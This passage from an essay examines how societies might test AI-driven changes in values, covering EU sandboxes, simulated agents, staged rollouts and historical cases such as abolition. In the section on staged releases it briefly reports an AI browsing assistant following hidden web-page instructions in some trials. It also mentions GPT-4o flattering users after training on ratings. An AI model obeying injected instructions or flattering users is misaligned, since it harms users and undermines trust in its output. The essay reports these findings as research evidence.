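Sandboxes and staged rollouts are temporary, so they are less of a burden than requiring a country to keep its norm indefinitely for others to study. A sandbox mainly keeps a trial small and easy to stop, while a staged rollout mainly provides comparison cases, because some people get the system later than others.

### What happens in a European sandbox

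*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the sandbox to British financial regulation in 2016. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies it to AI. A public authority and a developer agree on a plan, and the developer builds, trains or tests its system for a limited time under the authority's supervision, sometimes with real users. Joining is voluntary. The company behind the AI adviser could, for example, agree to try it in thirty firms before selling it to anyone else.

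The authority can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can reduce. The developer remains liable for damage to outsiders, but the authority won't fine the developer for breaking the AI Act if the developer follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report, which it may publish only if the developer agrees. If the adviser performed badly and the developer refused publication, other countries might learn about the failure only from the authority's annual reports on its sandbox.

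The EU changed its sandbox rules in the summer of 2026. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, each member state now has until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, a year longer than before. The Commission's AI Office may now also set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), these include most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer. That includes the big chat assistants, the systems most likely to affect a whole society's values.

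There is little experience with sandboxes so far. According to Marcelin, only Spain had one in operation in August 2025, with 12 high-risk systems. The Commission's detailed rules for running sandboxes were still a draft in March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them (EDPS, 2026). Marcelin also warns that developers may choose whichever country has the least demanding sandbox.

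The Act's stated aims for sandboxes include legal certainty, innovation, faster market access and evidence for regulators. A developer joins mainly to find out whether its product complies with the law. Articles 57 to 61, which cover sandboxes and real-world tests, don't require a comparison group. But a real-world testing plan has to describe the method, the population and the monitoring, so the authority and the developer could include a comparison group in the plan.

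They would also need their own definition of failure. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", defined as deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. If a test left every manager comfortable with false references, there would probably be no incident to report.

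### Reversing a letter and reversing its influence

Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. Employment is one of the high-risk areas, so software that ranks applicants by their references would probably fall under it, though an adviser that only drafts the letters might not. The authority must approve the developer's test plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The people in the test must give informed consent and can leave at any time. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by another six. The article also requires that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be "effectively reversed and disregarded".

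The 2026 amendments kept this reversal condition and extended Article 60 to more kinds of product. They also added an Article 60a for products such as cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. Osborne Clarke's text of that article requires national authorities to apply most of the conditions in Article 60, but not the reversal condition. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the new testing provisions. The main duties for high-risk systems in employment do not start until 2 December 2027.

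The reversal condition works well for decisions. If the ranking software rejects an applicant, a person can look at the application again. If the adviser writes a lenient letter, the firm can withdraw it and send a frank one. But the manager has read the adviser's argument that the lenient letter was kind, and may have come to agree with it. Withdrawing the letter would not undo any change in her views. The right to leave the test has the same limit, because a manager who leaves can have her personal data deleted but keeps whatever opinions she has formed.

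People can find it hard to disregard something on request. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and told them at random that they had done well or badly. Even after learning that the scores were fictitious, students given high scores rated their own ability higher than students given low scores did. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions persist. The students had formed these beliefs about a minor skill within an hour, so a moral view that someone has acted on for six months may be harder to shift.

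A sandbox could still help by measuring how much of the adviser's influence remains after people stop using it. Researchers could survey managers before the test, at the end of it, and a year after the managers stopped using the adviser. The legal limit applies to the test, so it need not prevent follow-up surveys of managers who consent. The surveys would provide direct evidence about whether changes in individuals' views can be reversed, but, like any small trial, they would provide much less evidence about a whole country.

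### Testing the adviser on simulated people

If the first users are simulated, nobody has to live with the adviser's influence. Researchers can instruct AI agents to play managers, applicants and employers, let them use the adviser for ten simulated years, and then start again. They can also run an identical population without the adviser for comparison. The simulation meets all three of the objection's conditions because its consequences are small however many agents it contains, researchers can undo it, and it has a comparison case. But people can learn about values from it only if the agents behave enough like human beings.

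Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. These simulated agents gave the same answers as their human counterparts about 69% of the time. When the people were asked again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only about 81% of the time, so the agents were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. The agents were worse at predicting how people would act in economic games.

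Predicting the effect of an intervention is closer to what a trial needs. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 US survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.85. This suggests a simulation could help researchers guess which of several versions of the adviser would shift opinion most. But the experiments mostly measured people's immediate reactions to a short text, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of daily use.

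Other tests are less encouraging. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer as thousands of different Americans. Its average ratings of political and social groups came close to those in a real survey, but the simulated people varied too little, and the same request gave different results a few months later. Newer models may do better. Too little variety would be a serious fault in a study of values, because a few stubborn managers might keep the old norm alive.

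Even with better models, researchers can only check simulated people against people who have already been surveyed, and nobody has yet surveyed a country after eight years with the adviser. An agent that perfectly reproduces a manager's present views may still be wrong about how those views would change. If the agents run on the same base model as the adviser, they may also share its tolerance for small lies, and so accept its drafts more readily than real managers would.

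Simulations are most reliable about the adviser itself, because they can test the real product with simulated users. Developers could check whether it suggests a false denial when a user seems worried, or whether its letters become more lenient each time they retrain it on the drafts that users accepted. They would have good reason to fix any problem they found before people used the adviser, but a good result would justify only a small human trial, not a national release.

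### Releasing the adviser in stages

The next step could be a staged release. Medical researchers call one version of this a stepped-wedge trial. In the Gambia in the late 1980s, health workers could not begin vaccinating every infant against hepatitis B at once, so they introduced the vaccine district by district in random order over about four years.

Suppose four regions get the adviser in a random order. The table shows the percentage of people in each region who approve of lenient references, with periods when the region has the adviser in bold. In this invented example, approval rises by 2 points per period in every region for reasons unrelated to the adviser, and the adviser adds 3 points for each period of use.

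| Region | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | **45** | **50** | **55** | **60** |
| B | 44 | 46 | **51** | **56** | **61** |
| C | 38 | 40 | 42 | **47** | **52** |
| D | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | **53** |

Nobody has the adviser in period 1, so the first column shows how the regions differed at first. Between periods 1 and 2, approval rises by 5 points in region A and by 2 in each of the others, which implies an effect of 3 points. By period 4, it has risen by 15 points in A and by 6 in D, so three periods of use have added 9 points. In period 5, every region has the adviser, so nobody can measure the effect of a fourth period of use this way.

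Regions that already have the adviser are poor comparison cases for those that have just received it. Between periods 4 and 5, approval rises by 5 points both in D, where the adviser is new, and in A, where its effect is still growing. Comparing the two would suggest that the adviser had no effect in D. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that a standard statistical method for staggered changes includes such comparisons in its average, so it can give misleading results when effects build up over time.

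The random order keeps the company from choosing to start with the region most eager for the adviser. But four regions have only 24 possible orders, so even the most striking pattern would have about a 4% chance of arising by luck. With eight regions, two at each step, there would be 2,520 possible orders.

Each period also has to last longer than the effect takes to appear. Otherwise, the next region would get the adviser because of a misleading result. If employers need two years to stop trusting letters, region D would have to wait at least six years longer than region A. If the most important effect is on children who grow up with the adviser, no practical schedule would be slow enough.

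To limit spillover, researchers could choose regions with separate labour markets and leave a wide border area out of the analysis. The company would also have to keep letters from region A out of the training data for region D's version.

The last requirement is a stopping rule, written before region A gets the adviser. The rule might stop the rollout if dismissals of new employees in A rise by 3 percentage points more than in the waiting regions. Researchers who check accumulating data three times at the usual 5% level will raise a false alarm about 11% of the time, so the rule should also fix the number of checks and require stronger evidence than that at each one.

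Writing the rule early also partly protects against a shifted standard. By period 3, people in A may sincerely believe that dismissals no longer matter. They might be right, but they shouldn't be able to change the rule alone. A change could require the agreement of the regions still waiting, whose values the adviser has not yet affected.

### Four rollouts that researchers could use

Staggered introductions have already let researchers measure changes in attitudes and behaviour across large populations, even though the order wasn't planned for research. In *The Power of TV*, Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) studied the arrival of cable television in rural India. They surveyed the same people in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of the villages got cable during that time. In those villages, women became less likely to say that it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and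 less likely to prefer sons. Some of the changes were as large as the difference associated with about five more years of education.

The main weaknesses are that few villages switched and that cable operators chose which ones. Women may also have learned from television which answers an educated interviewer would approve of. Most readers will regard the change as progress, but the villagers would have been less likely to agree before cable arrived. The design shows that cable changed their answers, but calling the change an improvement requires a separate moral judgment.

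In Brazil, researchers could look at what people did as well as what they said. The Globo television network expanded across the country in stages from 1965. Most leading female characters in its soap operas had one child or none, though Brazilian families were much larger at the time. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found that women in areas with Globo's signal were about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. Globo may have expanded first into areas that were changing anyway, though birth rates did not fall before its signal arrived. Births are also an imperfect measure of values, because a woman may have fewer children after learning about contraception even if she wants the same size of family as before.

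Between 2004 and 2010, China's government introduced a new high-school curriculum in different provinces at different times, with textbooks written partly to shape students' political views. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had narrowly missed the new curriculum in their province with those who were among the first to study it. Students who had studied it viewed China's political system more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on whether their behaviour changed was mixed. The students also attended one of the country's most selective universities, so they may pay more attention to textbooks than most students or be more careful about what they tell a surveyor.

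Facebook is the most similar of the four to an AI product. It opened to American colleges in groups between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) combined Facebook's opening dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The study compared whole colleges, so its estimate included effects on students who never joined. But more selective colleges tended to get Facebook first, the site of 2004 was much simpler than today's, and the study measured distress rather than values.

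These studies weaken the claim that a society-wide change leaves nothing to compare. Cable television, soap operas and a national curriculum all reached enormous numbers of people, yet researchers could still estimate some of their effects from the order in which they spread. But all four studies depended on some people getting the change later than others. After Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006, researchers could not use the same method to measure the effects of ten years of use. They also published their results years after the rollouts had ended, too late to stop them.

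### How AI companies stage their releases

AI companies often release products in stages, but for other reasons. In February 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its most expensive plan because it didn't have enough chips to serve everyone. Two months later, it let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, starting with paying subscribers and excluding most of Europe. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a version of its Claude assistant that could operate a web browser, with 1,000 subscribers from a waiting list. In January 2026, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, a service for medical questions, to a small group of early users, again excluding most of Europe.

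The companies did evaluate their systems before and during these releases. Anthropic reported that hidden instructions on web pages tricked its browsing assistant into harmful actions 23.6% of the time, and 11.2% of the time after it added new defences. OpenAI asked doctors to assess the quality of ChatGPT's answers about health. It also tested GPT-4.5's ability to persuade by having it try to talk another AI model, rather than a person, into giving it money. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its safety framework and said it would deal with the risk through its usage rules and other measures.

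None of these announcements reported whether early users' values had changed compared with those of people still waiting. The order of release would also have made the comparison difficult, because subscribers who pay the highest price or join a waiting list differ from other people in many ways, and Europeans live under different laws. The most useful case may be the memory feature, which Europeans and Americans on the same subscription got at different times. If someone had surveyed both groups beforehand, the delay could have been a rough natural experiment on what happens when an assistant begins to remember its user.

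Companies can measure how AI affects its users when they want to. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT, and measured participants' loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. A few questions about honesty, loyalty or fairness would have added little to the cost. For a staged release, a company would also have to randomise the order in which users receive it and let outsiders see the results, including any that might hurt sales.

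### Who can be asked to wait?

The fairness of delaying access depends partly on whether anyone knows that the adviser is good. In *The Ethics of Public Policy Experiments*, the philosopher MacKay argues that a government may randomly assign people to different policies when experts are uncertain whether any of them is better than the others or than the best policy it could already provide. If informed people disagree about whether the adviser will improve a country's values, those who wait for it are not clearly losing anything.

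A delay is harder to justify if the adviser is clearly beneficial. MacKay thinks a government should not withhold the best policy it can provide just to run a trial, but that it may use a lottery among people with equally strong claims if it can't reach everyone at once. Mexico randomised part of the rollout of its cash payments to poor families in the late 1990s for this reason. OpenAI's shortage of chips gave it a similar opportunity. A lottery among all its subscribers would have needed no extra computing power and would have produced much better evidence, though it would have removed a reason to buy the company's most expensive plan.

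MacKay's limit on delay applies to governments, because they owe their residents certain services. A private company owes nobody an AI adviser, so it may release one in any order it likes as long as it doesn't leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been. That condition is harder to meet than it seems. MacKay cites evidence that cash payments to some households can harm others by raising the price of foods such as meat and eggs. Applicants from region D could suffer similarly if they had to compete with glowing letters from region A.

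Private companies face a stricter standard on consent. A legitimate government can change welfare policy without each citizen's consent, and MacKay argues that it may therefore sometimes test a change without that consent too. A company lacks this authority. It can ask managers for consent when they sign up, but the adviser also affects applicants, employers and colleagues who have not consented.

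Van de Poel explains that asking everyone affected for consent would not work, because nobody could identify them all and each person could veto something that might benefit millions. The company also could not tell people what they were agreeing to, because the trial is meant to discover the technology's effects. He proposes that a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment instead, with protections against a majority sacrificing a few people for the general good. People should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, vulnerable people should get extra protection, and the risks and benefits should be shared fairly.

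Researchers could probably be honest about the purpose of a trial and still learn something from it. Managers who know that researchers are watching their values may guard against the adviser's influence, which could spoil the study. The autocomplete experiments suggest that this problem is limited, since warnings did not stop participants' attitudes from shifting.

The four-region schedule gives a rough idea of how much benefit is lost by waiting. If every region got the adviser in period 2, they would have 16 region-periods of use by the end of period 5. The staged schedule provides only 10, so if the adviser is good, the delay loses 6 region-periods of benefit. If the adviser is harmful and the comparison reveals this at the end of period 3, the staged rollout would have caused 3 region-periods of harm. A general release would have caused 8 if someone had noticed the problem just as early,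 and 16 if nobody had noticed by the end of period 5.

If a region-period of harm is as bad as a region-period of benefit is good, staging is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 55% in the first case and above 32% in the second. The second case is more realistic when a general release would leave nobody to compare with. A longer period of use would strengthen the case for staging, as it did for waiting in the option-value example.

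Competition may be a bigger obstacle than cost. If one company holds its adviser back from region D, a rival can sell a similar one there. The first company then loses customers, and researchers can no longer use region D as a comparison case. A company acting alone therefore has little reason to wait, even if its managers would prefer that every company waited. A regulator could require all developers to follow the same order, but people in the waiting regions might still reach the adviser through a VPN, as Italians did when their country blocked ChatGPT. They could also ask any general-purpose chatbot to write a reference.

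A staged rollout is more practical when one institution controls how people use AI for a particular purpose. A school system can decide when each district's pupils get an AI tutor, a health service can decide which hospitals use an AI system to advise patients, and a professional body can tell its members when they may use AI to write references. China's education ministry had this kind of control over the curriculum, which allowed Cantoni and his colleagues to measure the curriculum's effects. Such trials would be most informative about the uses of AI that institutions already supervise. Private chatbot conversations at home, which may account for much of AI's influence on people's values, would be much harder to stagger.

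## Does the objection defeat experimentalism or only controlled trials?

Nobody can stagger private conversations with an AI adviser, but experimentalists can reply that Dewey never asked for a controlled trial. In a passage that Pueyo Ibanez quotes, Dewey defines inquiry as the "controlled or directed transformation" of an uncertain situation. "Controlled" here means that people guide the change by an idea of what it should achieve. They don't have to leave a similar group unchanged for comparison. On this reading, a country experiments with lenient references if people think ahead about the results, watch what happens, and stay ready to revise both the norm and their goals.

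### Learning without a control group

Geologists learn a great deal without control groups. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had found that a thin layer of clay from that time was unusually rich in iridium, a metal that is rarer in the Earth's crust than in asteroids. They couldn't compare the Earth with one that no asteroid had hit, but their hypothesis implied that a huge crater of the same age might survive somewhere. In 1991, other researchers identified one under Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula.

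Historians also reason from traces. If a manager wrote in an email that she had not mentioned an employee's lateness because the adviser called it unkind, that would be evidence of the adviser's influence, and a thousand such emails from different firms would be good evidence. But they would not show how many people would have come to approve of leniency without the adviser, or whether the new norm is better.

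Dewey's method depends on more than finding causes, and a change that is fast, reaches everyone and alters the people judging it weakens some parts of the method more than others. Foresight is affected least, because people can exercise it before the adviser's release. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey thought that intelligent value judgments extend lessons from earlier cases to similar new ones. Employers already know that grades are less informative when nearly every student gets an A, so they can predict much the same about references when nearly all of them are glowing. People have less evidence for such predictions when nothing similar has happened before.

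The faster a change happens, the harder it is to watch its results. An employer may need two years to learn that letters are misleading him, while the norm spreads in months. The norm is also hard to revise, because habits operate below awareness and can outlast the reasons for them. Dewey thought it was magical thinking to expect willpower alone to change a habit. He placed his hopes in children, whose habits are not yet rigid, provided that their education taught them to question and experiment. An AI tutor that shared the adviser's norms might weaken that hope.

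The greatest difficulty is the shifted standard, since people can watch every consequence carefully and still approve of all of them.

### Can consequences choose between moral views?

The bioethicist John Arras raised a related problem. He took Dewey to mean that a moral view predicts what kind of character or society will result if people act on it, and objected that a correct prediction doesn't settle which society people should want. For example, supporters and critics of lenient references might both correctly predict that leniency will make the country more forgiving and less candid, and still disagree about whether leniency is good.

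In *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics*, Rydenfelt calls this the standard objection and thinks some of Dewey's defenders have answered it badly. One defence was that a surgeon can test her judgment by checking how well the patient recovers. But this assumes that recovery is the right goal, which a successful operation can't confirm.

Rydenfelt's own answer is that people may get what they wanted and find that it wasn't worth having, or wasn't worth what they gave up for it. Their emotions are part of the evidence for this. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Peirce, Rydenfelt holds that a feeling such as indignation can fit its object well or badly and can lead to a true or false judgment. Drink, medication or closeness to the people involved can distort such feelings, so inquirers have to weigh the feelings against everything else they know.

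This explains how experience can count against a goal, which Arras had denied. But when two people feel differently about the same result, someone has to decide whose feelings are more reliable, and the adviser may also have distorted them. After eight years of reading advice that frankness is cruel, a manager may feel real indignation at a frank letter. She can wait for the effects of a drink to wear off, but she can't remove the effects of the advice to find out how she would have felt without it.

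Rydenfelt adds that people can sometimes test a norm without changing their practices. Imagining the results may produce the relevant feelings, and earlier generations have already tested some norms by living with them. The history of slavery is a reason to be careful with both methods, since people lived with slavery for thousands of years and even its opponents were often bad at imagining its abolition.

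### What people learned from abolishing slavery

Abolition changed whole societies without a controlled trial. Nearly everyone now considers it an improvement, but people who grew up with the new norm would probably approve of it even if it weren't one. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries not to assume that the new norm is better and instead judges how the change came about. If people changed their minds because they had reduced their biases or learned from new ways of living, that is a reason to think the new norm is better.

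Argument alone often had little effect. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) begins with William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister and slaveholder in South Carolina who read a critique of slavery in 1835. He couldn't refute it without rejecting his republican principles, yet he went on justifying slavery. He later freed people he had enslaved and became an abolitionist, so the argument may have persuaded him slowly.

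Imagination could mislead opponents of slavery too. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson says the French philosopher Condorcet believed that slavery violated people's rights. But he imagined that sudden emancipation would ruin slaveholders and the economy, so he proposed making most slaves wait decades for freedom. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, and Anderson takes the difference as a sign of bias. She also points out that people often regret decisions they considered carefully. They should therefore trust their judgments about cases they have only imagined even less.

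Seeing the consequences was not enough either. John Newton worked in the slave trade and knew its cruelty first-hand. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious but had no moral scruples about the trade at the time. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

Anderson thinks the missing element was pressure from the people slavery harmed. Enslaved people wrote about what had happened to them, broke tools, left plantations without permission and escaped. She holds that people should be able to accept moral rules together, so she counts each act of resistance as evidence that slavery failed this test. Abolitionists also petitioned and boycotted sugar, which made the complaints harder to ignore.

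Comparison cases helped as well. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than poor workers in the North. Anderson answers that a steady stream of people escaped to the North, while no such stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. The escapes are powerful evidence because people risked severe punishment to make them, but this evidence depended on having free states nearby.

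In 1835, Alexis de Tocqueville compared the economies of the two banks of the Ohio River. Ohio had busier farms and faster growth than Kentucky, where slavery was legal, and he credited free labour for the difference. Settlers had chosen which side to live on, so the states may have differed in other ways, in line with Mill's objection. In any case, slavery would still have been wrong if Kentucky had been richer.

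The British Empire provided a larger comparison when it freed about 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean. Gabriel (2023) writes in the introduction to *Jubilee's Experiment* that the minister who presented the plan to Parliament in 1833 called it a "mighty experiment". Most colonies kept freed people in a form of forced labour called apprenticeship from 1834 to 1838, but Antigua freed everyone at once. James Thome and Horace Kimball, envoys of the American Anti-Slavery Society, visited Antigua, Barbados and Jamaica and reported that immediate freedom had worked better. *Antigua and the Antiguans*, another account from the period, says that planters' costs fell because they paid only for the workers they needed.

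Americans argued about the results for more than thirty years. Gabriel describes two measures that abolitionists used: whether freed people worked productively, and whether their education, religion and morals improved. On the first measure, Jamaica looked like a failure, because by the early 1840s it was producing about half as much sugar as before emancipation, while Barbados was producing slightly more than before. In *The English in the West Indies or the bow of Ulysses*, the Victorian historian James Anthony Froude explains that Barbados was too crowded for freed people to settle on unused land, so the planters always had plenty of labour.

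The fall in Jamaica's sugar production therefore partly reflected how many people had used their freedom to leave the plantations. A planter could call this a failure, while a family growing food on its own land could call it a success. Comparing the islands helped explain the fall but could not settle which measure of success to use, much as Arras would have expected. Freed people influenced that choice by striking, demanding fair contracts and leaving, and Gabriel argues that they forced American abolitionists to reconsider what success meant. Anderson similarly found that freed people's participation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States led to freer working arrangements than many white abolitionists would have derived from their principles.

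Even good comparisons didn't settle what other countries should do. In 1861 the journalist William Sewell published a survey of free labour in the British West Indies and expressly declined to draw any conclusion from it about slavery in the United States.

The objection's first premise, that people can reliably learn about values only from small, reversible trials with comparison cases, is therefore too strong. In the case of slavery, comparisons mainly helped to refute factual claims, such as that slaves were content. Argument, testimony and resistance did more to establish that slavery was wrong. But one case that most readers already regard as a success can't show that these methods are reliable in general, because movements for bad causes also protest and tell moving stories.

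Abolition also had an advantage that AI-driven value change might lack. Most enslaved people never came to believe that slavery was right, so they could judge it by another standard. An AI adviser might convince even applicants who lose jobs because of false references that such references are acceptable. The objection therefore still holds in a narrower form. A society can learn without a control group, but only if it includes people whose standards the change hasn't shaped and who can make others listen.

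### Does the objection prove too much?

Printing, compulsory schooling and television each changed values across whole societies without a control group, and few people now wish their country had refused them. If the lack of a control group made it unsafe to let AI change people's values, it would seem to have made these earlier changes unsafe too.

A defender of the objection can accept part of this. Nobody safely guided the changes that printing brought to Europe, which included more than a century of religious conflict. People who now approve of printing, schooling and television grew up with them, so their approval is weak evidence.

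These technologies also spread slowly enough to leave some comparison cases. The economist Jared Rubin found in 2014 that European cities with a printing press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. But this finding came about five centuries too late to inform decisions about printing. Societies can survive changes they can't guide, as they did with these earlier technologies. That is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't a reason to stop trying to guide the next change.

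Whether AI deserves more caution than printing and television depends on how it differs from them. Both took decades to reach most of their audiences, and AI has spread faster. But nobody has shown that a whole society's values are changing nearly as fast as people are adopting AI.

There is also good evidence that AI products share sources. Many assistants run on a few base models, and in the experiments on national writing styles, texts from different countries became more alike when the same model helped to write them. In many countries a single state television broadcaster once reached almost everyone too, but each country usually had its own. It is still conjecture that shared models will make values converge across borders.

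The evidence for feedback between AI and people's values is mixed. Publishers have long reprinted what sold, and broadcasters have watched their ratings. AI systems also learn from what people like. OpenAI said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Experiments show that AI can change what people think, too. But the evidence that these two effects form a loop that narrows a society's values consists mainly of formal models and the early-stage analysis of WildChat. The claim that such a loop would produce permanent lock-in is even more speculative.

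### When delay also entrenches values

Refusing a change can entrench values as well. If the country bans the adviser, people with a poor record may keep losing jobs under a norm that was too harsh, and they can't get those years back either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown describes the unusual political, social and religious circumstances that produced the movement against slavery. People had enormous economic and cultural incentives to deny that slavery was wrong. If Brown is right, societies that waited for a better time to act might have waited for centuries.

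Delay can also serve the people who profit from the old norm. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that apprenticeship was part of the slave-owners' compensation. Parliament's plan required formerly enslaved field workers to work unpaid for forty and a half hours a week until 1840. Their resistance, along with renewed campaigning in Britain, helped end the system two years early.

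The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for people who may just be attached to the way things are. Someone who opposes an adviser that makes people more lenient, and would also oppose one that makes them stricter, should explain why the current level of leniency is about right. One reasonable answer is that the current level has no special merit, but either adviser could make later correction harder.

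So irreversibility counts on both sides, though not always equally. In the earlier option-value example, waiting and learning the answer elsewhere was worth 6, and irreversible adoption was worth 2.4. Suppose the country has a probability d of losing its chance to adopt the adviser if it waits. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − d), which is still more than 2.4 as long as d is below 60%. For a commercial product, d is probably low, because the company will still want to sell it next year. For a fragile reform movement, it may be much higher. The values 6 and 2.4 are invented, but the calculation shows that people who fear delay and people who fear haste need to argue about the size of d.

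### What could guide the change instead?

A society that can't rely on experiments could instead impose a fixed constraint, such as a rule that the adviser must never write anything its user knows to be false. A legislature could pass the rule, or the company could build it into the adviser. The rule's mistakes would be hard to find, because it would prevent the cases that might reveal them. People would have to rely on complaints from users it had stopped, such as a manager who wanted to hide a former employee's whereabouts from a violent ex-husband. Rules derived from first principles are especially likely to be too broad. Putnam (1983) complains in *How Not to Solve Ethical Problems* that a priori arguments in ethics "always prove too much".

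A constraint deserves more trust if it records what people have learned and leaves them a way to correct it. The original US Constitution kept Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade anyone to amend that clause before then. The Thirteenth Amendment, by contrast, abolished slavery in 1865 after decades of testimony and a civil war, and people may still argue against it or try to repeal it.

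Under a precautionary rule, the company couldn't sell the adviser until it had shown that the adviser was safe. A regulator would usually decide how much proof to require. If it required too much, people would miss out on benefits, and they rarely complain about benefits they never received. They might notice the mistake by looking at a country that had allowed the adviser, so precaution needs comparison cases about as much as experimentalism does.

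Before the adviser's release, a citizens' assembly could deliberate and decide which changes in honesty people would accept. Syndicate's *Deweyan Experimentalism and the Problem of Method in Political Philosophy* discusses a book by the philosopher Joshua Forstenzer, who compares philosophy's role in such discussions to that of a chairperson. Susan Dieleman worries that this gives philosophers too much authority. Forstenzer replies that the role would give them no political power, and that people should examine the criteria for judging a policy as well as the policy itself. When discussing electricity, for example, they might ask whether to consider only humans or every creature that can feel.

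The assembly's written conclusions would be a useful record of the old standard. But its members would discover most of their mistakes only after the release, and Condorcet's plan shows how badly a thoughtful person can judge a society he has only imagined. If members used the adviser to prepare for the discussion, even the record would be less independent than it looked.

The last alternative is a second-order rule, which leaves the norm about references open and protects people's ability to revise it. A legislature could require hiring software to accept frank letters, limit any one supplier's share of the market, and make the adviser's licence expire every five years unless lawmakers renewed it. This seems the best of the four for AI-driven value change, because people can check whether the rule is working without first agreeing about leniency. Each year, a random sample of firms could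 go without the adviser for a month. If their managers could no longer write a useful reference, or other firms refused to read one, this would show that the country was losing the ability to go back.

Such a rule has limits. The yearly test would show whether managers could go back, but not whether they would recognise a good reason to. The rule also isn't neutral, since it favours open criticism over obedience to tradition. And a society that is free to revise its values can also revise them badly. After the American Civil War, southern states took only a few decades to undo many of the rights that freed people had gained. So lawmakers would still need a few constraints that are hard to repeal, such as the ban on slavery.
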